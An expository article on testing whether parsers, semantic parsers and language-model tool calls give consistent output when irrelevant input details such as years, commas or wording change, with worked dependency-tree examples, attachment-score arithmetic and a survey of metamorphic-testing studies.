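# Testing whether a parser's output stays consistent when only irrelevant details of the input change

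## What a parser produces and what consistent output means

A parser is a program that takes a sentence and returns a structure, such as a grammatical tree, a logical formula, a database query or a call to another piece of software. Other programs then use the structure instead of the sentence. A parser is consistent if its output stays the same when the sentence changes in ways that should not matter. For example, swapping one year for another, dropping an optional comma or rewording a question should not change the structure, apart from any changed words it contains.

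Consistency differs from correctness. A parser can return the same wrong structure for every version of a sentence, or the right structure for one version and a wrong one for the next. The short sentence *In 1872 the town elected a new council* is enough to show both.

### The dependency tree

In a dependency tree, each word except the root is attached to one other word, its head, and a label names the grammatical relation between the two. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, give three conditions for such a tree: it has a single root with no head, everything else has exactly one head, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word.

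The labels come from a fixed list. Universal Dependencies, an open project with more than 600 contributors, maintains the list that most multilingual work now uses. Its scheme has 17 part-of-speech tags, 24 morphological features (properties such as number or tense) and 37 relations, by the count in *Counting trees* (2025). Under that scheme the sentence looks like this:

| No. | Word | Tag | Features | Head | Relation |
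|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | ADP | none | 1872 | case |
| 2 | 1872 | NUM | NumForm=Digit, NumType=Card | elected | obl |
| 3 | the | DET | Definite=Def, PronType=Art | town | det |
| 4 | town | NOUN | Number=Sing | elected | nsubj |
| 5 | elected | VERB | Mood=Ind, Tense=Past, VerbForm=Fin | none | root |
| 6 | a | DET | Definite=Ind, PronType=Art | council | det |
| 7 | new | ADJ | Degree=Pos | council | amod |
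| 8 | council | NOUN | Number=Sing | elected | obj |

The verb is the root, with *town* as its subject (nsubj) and *council* as its object (obj). The year also depends on the verb, as an oblique nominal (obl), the relation for phrases that add a time, place or other circumstance. The preposition *In* depends on the year. Universal Dependencies' *obl* gives the same analysis for "They will arrive on Friday". Years get the tag NUM because Universal Dependencies' *NUM* generally counts words made of digits as cardinal numbers.

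One common kind of parser builds the tree in a single pass from left to right. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the program keeps a stack of unfinished words, and at each step a trained classifier selects one of three actions: move the next word onto the stack, hang the second word on the stack from the top one, or hang the top one from the second. In the running sentence, the parser reaches a point where *1872* and *town* are on top of the stack and *elected* is the next word. The right action is to move *elected* onto the stack, after which both *town* and *1872* can hang from it. If the classifier hangs *1872* from *town* instead, the year leaves the stack, and the basic algorithm cannot undo this. The classifier's input can include a numerical encoding of the words on the stack, so changing only the year may change which action it selects.

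Attaching the year to *town* is a plausible mistake for a parser trained on EWT, a large collection of annotated English. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, 3,097 of the 5,051 numerals in EWT have the relation nummod, which marks a number that counts something, as in *three towns*. Only 244 have obl, the relation *1872* should have.

### Gold parses and attachment scores

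EWT is a treebank, a collection of sentences with their trees. Human annotators draw the trees from scratch or correct the output of an automatic parser, and their final tree for a sentence is its gold parse. Developers use treebanks to train and evaluate parsers. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release.

A gold parse follows a convention, and annotators do not always use the same one. In *Date and Time in Universal Dependencies*, Zeman (2021) surveyed how treebanks handle dates and found the annotations "far from consistent". For the year in the running sentence, the English guideline uses plain obl because the year follows a preposition, but Zeman would use the more specific label obl:tmod, for expressions of time. There is less room for choice about nummod, because Zeman argues that a year in a date is a label and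 does not express a quantity, so it should not take nummod.

Attachment scores are the usual measure of a parser's accuracy. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share with both the right head and the right relation. Suppose a parser makes two mistakes on the running sentence. It attaches *1872* to the wrong head, *town*, as nummod, and it attaches *council* to the right head, *elected*, but wrongly labels it a subject. Seven of the eight words have the right head, so UAS is 7/8, or 87.5%. Six have the right head and label, so LAS is 6/8, or 75%.

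Under the 2018 competition rules in Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation*, punctuation marks count as words, and the scorer ignores label subtypes, so obl:tmod and obl earn the same credit. The parser may also have to find the word boundaries itself. LAS therefore combines precision P (correct relations divided by the number of words the parser produced) with recall R (correct relations divided by the number of words in the gold parse), as 2PR/(P+R). If a parser splits *1872* into *18* and *72* and gets everything else right, it produces nine words, while the gold parse has eight. The year has no match in the gold parse, and *In* loses its credit too because its head has no match, which leaves six correct relations. P is 6/9 and R is 6/8, so LAS is 12/17, or about 71%.

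LAS ignores tags and features. A parser that tagged *1872* as a noun and put it in the right place would lose nothing.

### Queries and tool calls

Plenty of parsers return no tree at all. A semantic parser turns a sentence into something a machine can execute, often a database query. For the question *Which towns elected a new council in 1872?* the output might be:

```
SELECT town FROM elections WHERE body = 'council' AND year = 1872
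```

A language model connected to other software writes tool calls, which name a function and fill in its arguments. For the request *Find newspaper reports on the council election of 1872*, it might return:

```
{"tool": "search_newspapers",
 "arguments": {"topic": "council election", "year": 1872}}
```

These outputs have no heads or relations, but each has one slot for the year and other parts that the year should not affect. If the year in the question changes to 1654, the query should end in 1654 and otherwise stay the same. If the new query lacks the condition on *body*, or the model calls a different function, the system is inconsistent in the same sense as a parser that attaches *1654* to a different head than the original year had.

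### The definition

Write x for the original input and f(x) for the parser's output. An edit e turns x into e(x). For every edit the tester must first state its effect on the correct output; call that effect T. The parser is consistent on x under e if

f(e(x)) = T(f(x))

In words, parsing the edited sentence gives the same result as parsing the original and then making the matching change in the output.

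When the edit swaps 1872 for 1654, T replaces the numeral and its dictionary form in the second row of the table and leaves every tag, feature, head and relation unchanged. When the edit deletes the comma from *In 1872, the town elected a new council*, T removes the comma's node from the nine-node tree and renumbers the words after it. When the edit rewords a question without changing its meaning, T changes nothing, and the parser should produce the same query as before. A batch is the set of edited versions made from one original, and a parser is consistent across the batch if the equation holds for all of them. For a batch of year swaps, this means the parser produces the same tree each time except for the numeral.

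The gold parse does not appear in the equation. The tester chooses T to match how the edit changes the correct parse, then applies T to whatever the parser returned, right or wrong. If g(x) is the gold parse of x, then g(e(x)) = T(g(x)) by the choice of T. So if a parser is consistent and parses the original correctly, then f(e(x)) = T(f(x)) = T(g(x)) = g(e(x)), which means it also parses the edited version correctly.

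A consistent parser that gets a sentence wrong will also get it wrong after a year swap, because the swap is reversible and T preserves the mistake. Deleting a comma, however, can take a consistent parser from wrong to right. This happens if its only mistake was attaching the comma to *town*, because T removes that mistake along with the comma. T also has to cover trees that no annotator would draw. For example, a parser might attach *the* to the comma, which leaves *the* without a head once the comma is deleted. The tester needs a rule for such cases before the test begins, such as attaching words left without a head to the deleted node's head.

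The table below shows how four invented parsers analyze the running sentence before and after the year changes from 1872 to 1654. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the original sentence. All four parsers give every word except the year the correct head and label in both versions.

| Parser | Where *1872* hangs | Where *1654* hangs | LAS before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | *elected*, obl | *elected*, obl | 8/8, 8/8 |
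| Right and inconsistent | *elected*, obl | *town*, nummod | 8/8, 7/8 |
| Wrong and consistent | *town*, nummod | *town*, nummod | 7/8, 7/8 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | *town*, nummod | *council*, nummod | 7/8, 7/8 |

The two parsers that start out wrong both have an LAS and a UAS of 7/8 before and after the swap. LAS counts mistakes but does not record where they fall, so it cannot distinguish a parser that always misplaces the year in the same way from one that misplaces it in a new way each time. The difference is large for a program that collects dates, because it can recover every year from the consistent parser by looking for a numeral under the subject. A parser that starts out wrong can also be inconsistent by switching to the right answer. If the inconsistent parser had attached *1654* to *elected* as obl after the swap, its score would have risen and the equation would still have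 failed.

### From robustness to consistent errors

The idea of grading a parser against its own output came from work on noisy text. In the early 2000s, researchers wanted parsers whose output stayed stable when the input contained errors, a property they called robustness. Foster (2004) compared parses of ungrammatical sentences with parses of their corrected versions, while Bigert and colleagues used a program to insert typing errors at increasing rates. Kakkonen (2007), in *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation*, reviewed both and turned the comparison into two scores. The unlabelled robustness score is the share of sentence pairs, one clean and one noisy, for which the parser returns exactly the same structure. The labelled score also requires every label to match. Neither gives partial credit. In the notation above, each score is the share of pairs that satisfy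 f(e(x)) = T(f(x)), where e misspells a word and T changes only its spelling.

Kakkonen compared each parser's output on noisy sentences with its own output on the clean versions for practical reasons. Grading against gold parses would have meant annotating both the clean and the noisy text in the output format of every parser under test, while comparing a parser with itself requires no annotation. The method relies on what Kakkonen calls a simplifying assumption, that a parser which returns a similar analysis for both versions is coping well with the noise. As a result, a parser that makes the same mistake on both versions still gets a full score.

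Kakkonen (2008), in *Robustness Evaluation of Two CCG, a PCFG and a Link Grammar Parsers*, applied the scores to four English parsers. The test set began with 19 sentences from a public web page. Kakkonen misspelled one, two or three words at a time by hand, with one deleted, added or swapped character per word, and never let the result form another valid word. This gave 443 noisy sentences, 255 of them with a single misspelling. The figures are the percentage of sentences whose parse survived unchanged:

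| Parser | Structure, one misspelling | Structure and labels, one misspelling | Structure, three misspellings | Structure and labels, three misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&C | 72.9 | 60.8 | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| StatCCG | 72.5 | 58.8 | 30.9 | 20.2 |
| Stanford | 71.0 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 1.1 |
| Link Grammar | 40.4 | 22.0 | 8.5 | 3.2 |

With one misspelling, the Stanford parser matches the leading parsers when only structure is compared, but scores half as high when labels also count, so its rating depends heavily on what the tester means by "the same". The C&C parser returned nothing for 23 of the correct sentences in the one-misspelling set, and Kakkonen counted these as failures. Without them, its structural score would have been 80.2. The small gaps between C&C and StatCCG deserve little weight because all 443 sentences were derived from the same 19.

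Kakkonen also compared the robustness scores with published accuracy figures and saw a correlation. C&C was the most accurate parser and the most robust overall, and Link Grammar was last on both measures. But four parsers are very few for such a claim, and the middle two ranked differently on each measure, with Stanford more accurate and StatCCG more robust. Kakkonen points out that the method does not suit parsers built to check grammar. For them, refusing to parse a faulty sentence is the correct output, because the error is a relevant change to the input.

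Kalpakchi and Boye (2021), in *Minor changes make a difference*, removed noise such as misspellings from the test. They replaced years in treebank sentences with other four-digit numbers, so every version was as well formed as the original. Kakkonen had used consistent output as a proxy for coping with errors, whereas Kalpakchi and Boye wanted consistency for its own sake. They had built a system that generates reading-comprehension questions from the trees of an off-the-shelf parser, and a rule in such a system may never fire if the parser has picked the wrong head. They reasoned that it was unrealistic to assume correct trees, but that if the errors were at least the same each time, a developer could still find usable patterns in them.

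Their strict standard requires all relations, tags and features in a batch to match exactly, and the trees may differ only in the numeral itself. They left UAS and LAS out of their results, partly because one wrong arc near the root lowers the score by only one word but can make the whole tree useless to the program that depends on it. The scores had also moved by less than one percentage point in an experiment where many of the trees changed.

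## Deciding whether consistency is the property you need

People want consistent parsers for three main reasons. Programs that apply rules to parse trees depend on the trees keeping their shape, later programs can compensate for an error that stays the same, and testers can measure consistency without gold parses. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and some uses need correct output far more than consistent output.

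### Rules that read trees

Suppose a program collects dated events from local histories. It has one rule, with three steps:

1. Find the root of the tree, and continue only if its tag is VERB.
2. Among the root's dependents, look for a word with the tag NUM and the relation obl that has the preposition *in* attached to it.
3. Record that number as the year, together with the verb, its subject and its object.

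If the parser returns the gold parse for *In 1872 the town elected a new council*, the program records the year 1872 with *elected*, *town* and *council*. If the year is changed to 1505 and the same parser attaches it to *town* as nummod, step 2 finds no match and the program records nothing. It reports no error, because most sentences contain no date and the rule usually fails to match.

Another rule might match when it should not. If the program also writes quiz questions and treats every nummod as a count, it turns the 1505 sentence into *How many towns elected a new council?*, with the answer 1505.

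Kalpakchi and Boye had such failures in mind. In their experiment, the parser's trees for one long English sentence fell into ten groups depending on the number in the sentence. The tree for the year 1872 matched those for 1844 and 1883, but 1505 got a different one. A developer who wrote a rule from the 1872 tree could not have relied on that rule for 1505.

The argument covers only the parts of a tree that some rule uses. The date rule doesn't use *new*, so it would not matter here if the label on *new* varied with the year. A developer who knows all the rules can run a narrower test that compares the recorded events instead of the trees, but someone who publishes a parser for unknown users has to compare whole trees.

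### Correcting a stable error

If a parser attaches every year to the subject, the developer can add a rule that looks for years there, as long as the tree still distinguishes a misplaced year from a real count. Here it does, because the preposition in *in three towns* attaches to *towns*, while the preposition before a misplaced year attaches to the year. A statistical model trained on the parser's output could learn the same correction from examples.

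However, stability alone does not make an error correctable, because the parser must still give different trees to inputs that need different treatment. If the parser also moved the preposition to *town*, the year would look much more like a count, and the new rule would no longer work.

An unstable error is harder to correct. Most syntactic parsers return the same tree each time they process an unchanged sentence, so a developer could in principle list which years produce which tree. But in Kalpakchi and Boye's sentence, the groups of years that produced the same tree followed no useful pattern. One group contained 1308, 1415 and 1964, and another contained 1128, 1205 and 2024. The developer would need a separate correction for each group and would have no reason to expect the same groups in the next sentence.

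Errors can also cancel out in a comparison if they occur at the same rate in both groups. Suppose a historian uses a program to search for dated events in 1,000 sentences about the sixteenth century and 1,000 about the nineteenth, and each sentence contains one date. If the program misses 10% of the dates from each century, it finds 900 events in each, and the historian correctly concludes that the numbers are equal. If it misses 40% of the sixteenth-century dates because the parser treats those years differently, but still misses 10% of the nineteenth-century dates, it finds 600 events in the sixteenth century and 900 in the nineteenth, and the historian wrongly concludes that the number increased.

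### Testing without a gold parse

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. A gold parse is an oracle for a treebank sentence, but most text has no gold parse. Testers call this lack the test oracle problem, and it affects many kinds of software. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to verify that no shorter path exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If a tester runs the program both ways and the distances differ, at least one is wrong.

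Chen and colleagues named this method metamorphic testing, and the rule that connects the runs is called a metamorphic relation. For example, suppose a program calculates sines to 100 digits, and the tester does not know the digits of sin 1.234. Because sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 (about 1.9076) and check that the results agree apart from rounding. A disagreement reveals a fault, but a faulty program can still pass, such as one that always returns twice the sine.

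Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A metamorphic relation requires that whenever the inputs are related in one way, the outputs are related in another. For the sine program, the input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is equality. For a parser, the input relation is x₂ = e(x₁) and the output relation is f(x₂) = T(f(x₁)), so the consistency equation is a metamorphic relation.

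Consistency testing is attractive mainly because it saves labelling work. A tester writes a relation once and can then generate and check any number of inputs, whereas annotators must label inputs one by one (Terragni 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). Terragni suggests rerunning the tests whenever the model or its instructions change and watching the failure rate. The method also suits buyers who can query a commercial system but cannot inspect it. *Evaluation of Chinese Natural Language Processing System Based on Metamorphic Testing* compares services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in this way. In one example, replacing the name Xiaoming with Xiaohong in both sentences of a pair raised their similarity score from 0.72 to 0.78.

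Testing for consistency reduces the need for labels but produces false alarms. When Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 apparent failures, they judged only about 62% to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was unsuitable edits, such as a misspelling that made a question unintelligible. Others came from comparing free-text answers, since two different wordings can both be right. This problem did not arise in a task with only three possible answers. Trees can also be compared exactly, so a year-swap test on a parser should produce a smaller share of false alarms than Cho and colleagues found.

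### Kinds of relation for language systems

Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, found that most relations for language systems start from one input and edit it. They sort the edits by size. Character-level edits include typing errors, word-level edits include synonyms, and sentence-level edits add, remove, reorder or reword whole sentences. They then sort the relations by what the outputs must satisfy. The right-hand column applies their three output properties to parsers:

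| Output property | Requirement | Example for a parser |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The outputs are the same | A year swap changes only the numeral in the tree |
| Similarity | A similarity score exceeds a threshold that the tester chose | Trees for two wordings share at least 90% of their relations |
| Order | One output ranks above or below the other | Adding a condition to a question yields a query that returns no more rows |

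Consistency belongs in the first row, once T has made its change.

Manino and colleagues added three classes of relation that need more than one starting input:

- **Pairwise systematicity** compares two inputs before and after the same edit. They added a neutral sentence to pairs of film reviews and checked that the review with the more positive score kept its lead. A set of 10,605 reviews gave more than 112 million pairs, and the model broke the relation in 4.5% to 10% of cases, depending on the sentence.
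- **Pairwise compositionality** checks whether differences in a model's internal representations carry through to its output as expected. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another failed about 41% of these tests, little better than chance.
- **Three-way transitivity** checks that if a model calls A and B synonyms, and B and C, it also calls A and C synonyms. The model they tested failed in 61% to 81% of cases across four languages. Some of these failures may be legitimate, since a word with two meanings can have two synonyms that mean different things.

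Parsers have received little attention in this literature. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, covering 24 language tasks. None of the tasks is syntactic or semantic parsing, and the nearest, part-of-speech tagging, has four relations. Their search found no suitable paper from before 2018, but it required the word "metamorphic", so it could miss earlier work that used other terms, such as Kakkonen's 2007 robustness scores, which had the same form.

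### Objections to relying on consistency

If a parser makes the same error every time, repeating the parse with irrelevant details changed will neither average the error out nor reveal it. Suppose one parser attaches the year correctly in 35 of 50 versions of a sentence that differ only in the year. A majority vote gives the right attachment, and the user can see from the other 15 trees that something is wrong. If another parser makes the same mistake in all 50, the majority vote is wrong and the user gets no warning. A user who can parse every sentence many times may therefore do better with the inconsistent parser.

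Cho and colleagues measured how often tests miss errors in this way. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other language models, using 36 relations, most of which required the same answer before and after an edit. In about 27% of tests the model passed although its answer to the original input was wrong, and in another 10% the original answer was wrong and the model failed. The relations therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. In about 11% of tests the model failed although its original answer was right. Such failures usually point to a problem with the edited version, which labels on the originals could not reveal, though some will have been false alarms.

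In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat when asked the same question again. They collected one answer to each question with randomness switched off and 15 with it on, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector based on disagreement between answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low scores are unsurprising, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of disagreement. The result on model size is more informative, although some of the self-consistent errors might have changed if the questions had been reworded.

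A consistent error is easy to find once someone checks a single output. If a parser gives matching trees for 50 versions of a sentence that differ only in the year, comparing one tree with a gold parse shows whether all 50 are right or all 50 are wrong. If the parser is inconsistent, someone has to compare the gold parse with every distinct tree, and the result is weaker evidence about years outside the test. A second system can also help reveal consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' study, a model from another developer consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one model made self-consistent errors.

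A system can be stable because it ignores its input. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model voted for a water-quality policy in all 600 trials, regardless of the policy's price. A tester therefore also needs edits that should change the output.

Consistency matters least when a person reads and acts on each output separately. A student looking up the structure of one sentence gains nothing from knowing that the parser would make the same mistake if the sentence mentioned a different year. Consistency helps such readers only when they compare outputs, for example when two colleagues word the same database question differently and get different totals.

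### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed largely around psychological and educational tests, distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability means that a result stays stable when nothing relevant has changed, while validity means that evidence supports the meaning people give to the result.

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies three forms of reliability to language models. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between equivalent versions with different wording. Internal consistency is agreement between different questions about the same trait. A consistency test on a parser measures parallel-forms reliability, because an irrelevant edit creates an equivalent version of the input. Repeated runs on an unchanged sentence don't measure this. *A validity-guided workflow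 for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that turning down a model's randomness leaves its sensitivity to wording untested.

Validity requires evidence from outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks reliability and validity separately. The researchers tested reliability by rewording questionnaire items, reversing the answer options and changing the final punctuation. They tested validity by examining whether models that scored as sexist on a questionnaire also used sexist language in reference letters. For a parser, the outside evidence is a gold parse or the success of the program that uses the tree.

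Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score is the sum of a true part and random error, and its reliability r is the share of its variance that comes from the true part. The score's correlation with any other measure that is unrelated to the error cannot exceed √r. A reliability of 0.40 therefore limits the correlation to about 0.63.

The size of the largest group of matching trees limits how many of a parser's trees can be correct. When only the year in a sentence changes, all the correct trees must match apart from the numeral. If the largest matching group contains 30 of 50 trees, at least 20 are wrong, and a tester can work this out without a gold parse. For one of Kalpakchi and Boye's sentences, the trees fell into ten groups and the largest had eight trees, so at most eight could be correct, though in fact none were.

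Given a sound edit and a sound comparison, inconsistency proves that errors exist, but a consistent parser may still be wrong every time.

### Which uses need which property

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone will adapt to the parser's errors before relying on its output.

| Use | Property needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules or training a model on one parser's output | Consistency first | The developer can often work around a stable error |
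| Comparing counts between periods or groups | Consistency | Equal error rates cancel out, and unequal ones look like real differences |
| Checking whether an update made a system less stable | Consistency | The same tests can run before and after without gold parses |
| Reporting how often a construction occurs | Correctness | A stable error biases the total |
| Giving a person one tree or answer to read | Correctness | The reader never sees the other versions |
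| Running queries or tool calls without review | Both | A stable mistake affects every user, and an unstable one gives different answers to the same question |

The word "reliable" can obscure this choice. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use it in the engineer's sense of dependably performing the intended function, which includes getting the right result. They require anyone claiming reliability to state what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, and the supporting evidence. For the date collector, a failure could be a missing or wrong year, and the conditions could be English sentences with years from 1100 to 2100.

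If a use needs the parser to be both consistent and accurate, it makes sense to test consistency first because that requires no annotation. Any batch with conflicting trees contains at least one error. Annotators can then check one sentence from each remaining batch to find errors the parser made on every sentence in it.

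## Choosing edits that leave the right output unchanged

An edit's effect on a sentence's meaning doesn't determine its effect on the correct parse. Replacing *1872* with *1654* in *In 1872 the town elected a new council* changes the meaning, but every word keeps its head and label. The passive version, *In 1872 a new council was elected by the town*, keeps the meaning but changes the tree. Under the rules in Universal Dependencies' *Valency-Changing Operations*, the old object becomes the subject and the old subject becomes an oblique, so *council* goes from obj to nsubj:pass and *town* from nsubj to obl:agent. The tree also gains nodes for *was* and *by*.

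Edits must preserve sentence structure when testing a syntactic parser and meaning when testing a semantic parser. *Which towns elected a new council in 1872?* and *By which towns was a new council elected in 1872?* have different syntax trees but should produce the same query. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) requires edits to preserve meaning exactly, because if an edit changes the meaning even slightly, a different query may be correct.

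Year swaps work for both kinds of parser. They change only one value in a question's meaning, so the tester knows exactly how the query should change. In principle, a tester could also test a syntactic parser by putting sentences in the passive, with a T that relabels the subject and object and adds the two nodes. But T would then need a rule for every wrong tree, including trees in which the parser found no object.

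### Six families of edit

| Edit | Example | Correct output after the edit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot substitution | *1872* becomes *1654* | Same tree or query, apart from the number | The number is a quantity, not a year |
| Same-category word substitution | *new council* becomes *large council* | Same tree, apart from the word; usually a different query | The new word needs a different construction |
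| Punctuation | *In 1872, the town* loses its comma | Same tree without the comma; same query | The comma ruled out another reading |
| Misspelling | *council* becomes *councjl* | Same tree, apart from the spelling; same query | The misspelling is another real word |
| Paraphrase | *Which towns elected* becomes *Name the towns that elected* | Different tree; same query | The new wording drops or adds a condition |
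| Schema reordering | The database description lists *year* before *town* | Same query | The output depends on the order |

**Slot substitution.** Kalpakchi and Boye found years by searching for any four digits with a space on each side. This pattern misses the year in *In 1872, the town* because a comma follows it, and it also matches prices and temperatures. When a number appeared more than once in a sentence, they replaced every occurrence. The numbers they list for one sentence include 1413, 1505, 1564 and 1759 twice each, so some of the sentence's 50 versions were identical. Drawing numbers without repeats would avoid this.

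They suggest place names, pronouns and currencies as further slots to test, but these are harder to swap than years. *Leeds* can replace *York*, but replacing it with *New York* adds a node to the tree. Replacing *he* with *she* changes a gender feature, so T must change that feature too. *50 euros* can replace *50 dollars*, but *€50* puts the currency before the number.

**Same-category word substitution.** In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) tested translation software by replacing one noun or adjective at a time. They hid the word and had BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, propose others that fit the context. They warn that a method that ignores context might turn *He came to a fork in the road* into *He came to a plate in the road*. That sentence is odd, but a syntactic parser should still give it the same tree. Verbs are riskier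 to replace, even with other verbs. If *became* replaces *elected* in the running sentence, *council* is no longer an object.

Word substitutions for testing semantic parsers need synonyms, and whether two words are synonyms depends on the context. In an example from *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a testing tool changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about leaving a phone plugged in. Names cause similar problems. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synonym substitution with a psychology question in which the answer *Hierarchy of needs* becomes *Ladder of necessities*, which is no longer the name of Maslow's theory. In a database question, *assembly* is a poor substitute for *council* if the database records them as different bodies.

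**Punctuation.** Removing the comma from *In 1872, towns across the county elected councils* can make it seem that the elections took place in 1,872 towns. Removing other commas changes only the meaning. *The councillors, who had lost, resigned* implies that all the councillors had lost, but without the commas it means that only the losers resigned. Universal Dependencies gives the relative clause the same relation in both versions, so removing these commas is a suitable test for a syntactic parser but not for a semantic one.

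**Misspelling.** Bigert, Knutsson and Sjöbergh, in *Automatic Evaluation of Robustness and Degradation in Tagging and Parsing*, used only misspellings that do not form real words. If *from* becomes *form*, the correct tree may change, so a parser that returns a different tree may be right. If *elected* becomes *ejected*, the tree stays the same but the query should change. Bigert and colleagues concede that a sentence with a non-word has no straightforward interpretation, but argue that the original reading is still the most plausible. Numbers should not be misspelled either, since a typo in *1872* can produce another valid year.

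**Paraphrase.** Some paraphrases follow grammatical rules. Kostić and colleagues used a parser to find sentences suitable for eight transformations, then used a language model to rewrite them. For example, they put a sentence into the passive only if it had a nominal subject and a direct object, the subject was not *it*, and the main verb was not *have*. The last condition prevents sentences like *A car is had by her*. However, a parsing error can let an unsuitable sentence through.

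Huang, Li and colleagues used looser methods, including back translation, which translates a question into another language and back. It turned *what state is the largest in population* into *state with the largest population*. They also randomly replaced function words, such as prepositions and articles, with others. They did not have people check these edits, reasoning that they rarely alter meaning. But one of their three datasets consists of questions about flights, where swapping *from* and *to* reverses the journey.

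**Schema reordering.** Many semantic parsers receive a description of the database or tool along with the question. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM tool that can reorder such descriptions when they are written in JSON Schema, a format that specifies which inputs a program accepts. The reordered schema accepts the same inputs, so the correct tool call should not change. However, reordering can change the correct output if that output refers to positions, as in a call that assigns unnamed arguments by order. The tester should therefore reorder only properties that the call identifies by name.

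### Checking the edits

The most direct way to check an edit is to ask people, but the wording of the question matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. It recommends asking judges how strongly they agree, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the edit preserves the meaning, and accepting edits whose average score exceeds a threshold.

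*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives more specific instructions. Native speakers had to reject a paraphrase if, for example, it flipped a negation, reversed a comparison, swapped subject and object, or changed a number, name or date. They judged naturalness separately and wrote a correction for any paraphrase that failed either check. A year swap would fail under these instructions, although it is a good edit for testing a syntactic parser. To check trees, the tester instead needs annotators to parse a sample of edited sentences without seeing the original trees, and then compares their parses with the result of applying T to the original gold parses.

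*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) concluded from a study with 20 participants that most of its edits needed no human supervision. The edits that might need filtering were made by deleting words, replacing words with synonyms, adding or removing negation, or changing word order.

Automatic filters take less work than manual checks. One common filter converts the original and edited sentences to lists of numbers representing their meaning, and rejects the pair if the lists are not similar enough. Huang, He and colleagues point out that the similarity score can stay high when a single word changes, because all the other words still match. Their method also compares short stretches of text, usually five words long, around each change.

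A language model can also judge each pair. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that such judges often accept paraphrases that are far too long or read like riddles, so it uses a more detailed prompt and keeps only paraphrases that get the top score. Tran found that a judge was also unreliable on reordered schemas, treating the new order as a new message. For schemas, it is better to use a validator, a program that tests inputs against a schema, to confirm that both versions accept and reject the same examples.

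A tester can also generate paraphrases from the gold query instead of the original question. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) gave a language model each gold query with its database schema and asked for ten questions that the query would answer. Over 98% of these questions scored above 0.6 for similarity to the original, the level at which expert annotators found the meaning intact. Their grammatical similarity to the originals averaged only 0.65 to 0.70, so they would be unsuitable for testing whether a syntactic parser returns the same tree.

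The method can still lose details. One original question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. The paraphrase is *What is the distribution of countries across different continents?* Safarzadeh and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but the paraphrase no longer asks for the id. A parser that omits the id answers the paraphrase correctly but fails when its result is compared with the gold query's.

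### How many edits survive

The share of valid edits varies widely between studies. In crowdsourced checks, Huang, Li and colleagues kept 83% of content-word substitutions, 82% of back translations and 61% of reorderings. Two other studies used language models to judge whether edits were valid. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) checked typing errors, deleted function words, and merged or split words in benchmark questions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) checked paraphrases of the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering.

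| Source | Edits | Test of validity | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, He and colleagues | Word substitutions from four testing methods | People judged whether the test case was a false alarm | 56% |
| Safarzadeh and colleagues | Questions generated from gold queries | Similarity above 0.6 | Over 98% |
| Tran | Formatting, equivalent notation and padding | A model judged whether the meaning was the same | 100% |
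| Tran | Word-level edits | A model judged whether the meaning was the same | 74% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Word-level edits | A model judged whether the answer was the same | 99.8% |
| *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* | Paraphrased reasoning | A model judged whether the steps were equivalent | 92% to 98% |

The low figure from Huang, He and colleagues may partly reflect how the tools choose words. Some were designed to attack models by finding substitutions that change the output, which often happens when a substitution changes the meaning.

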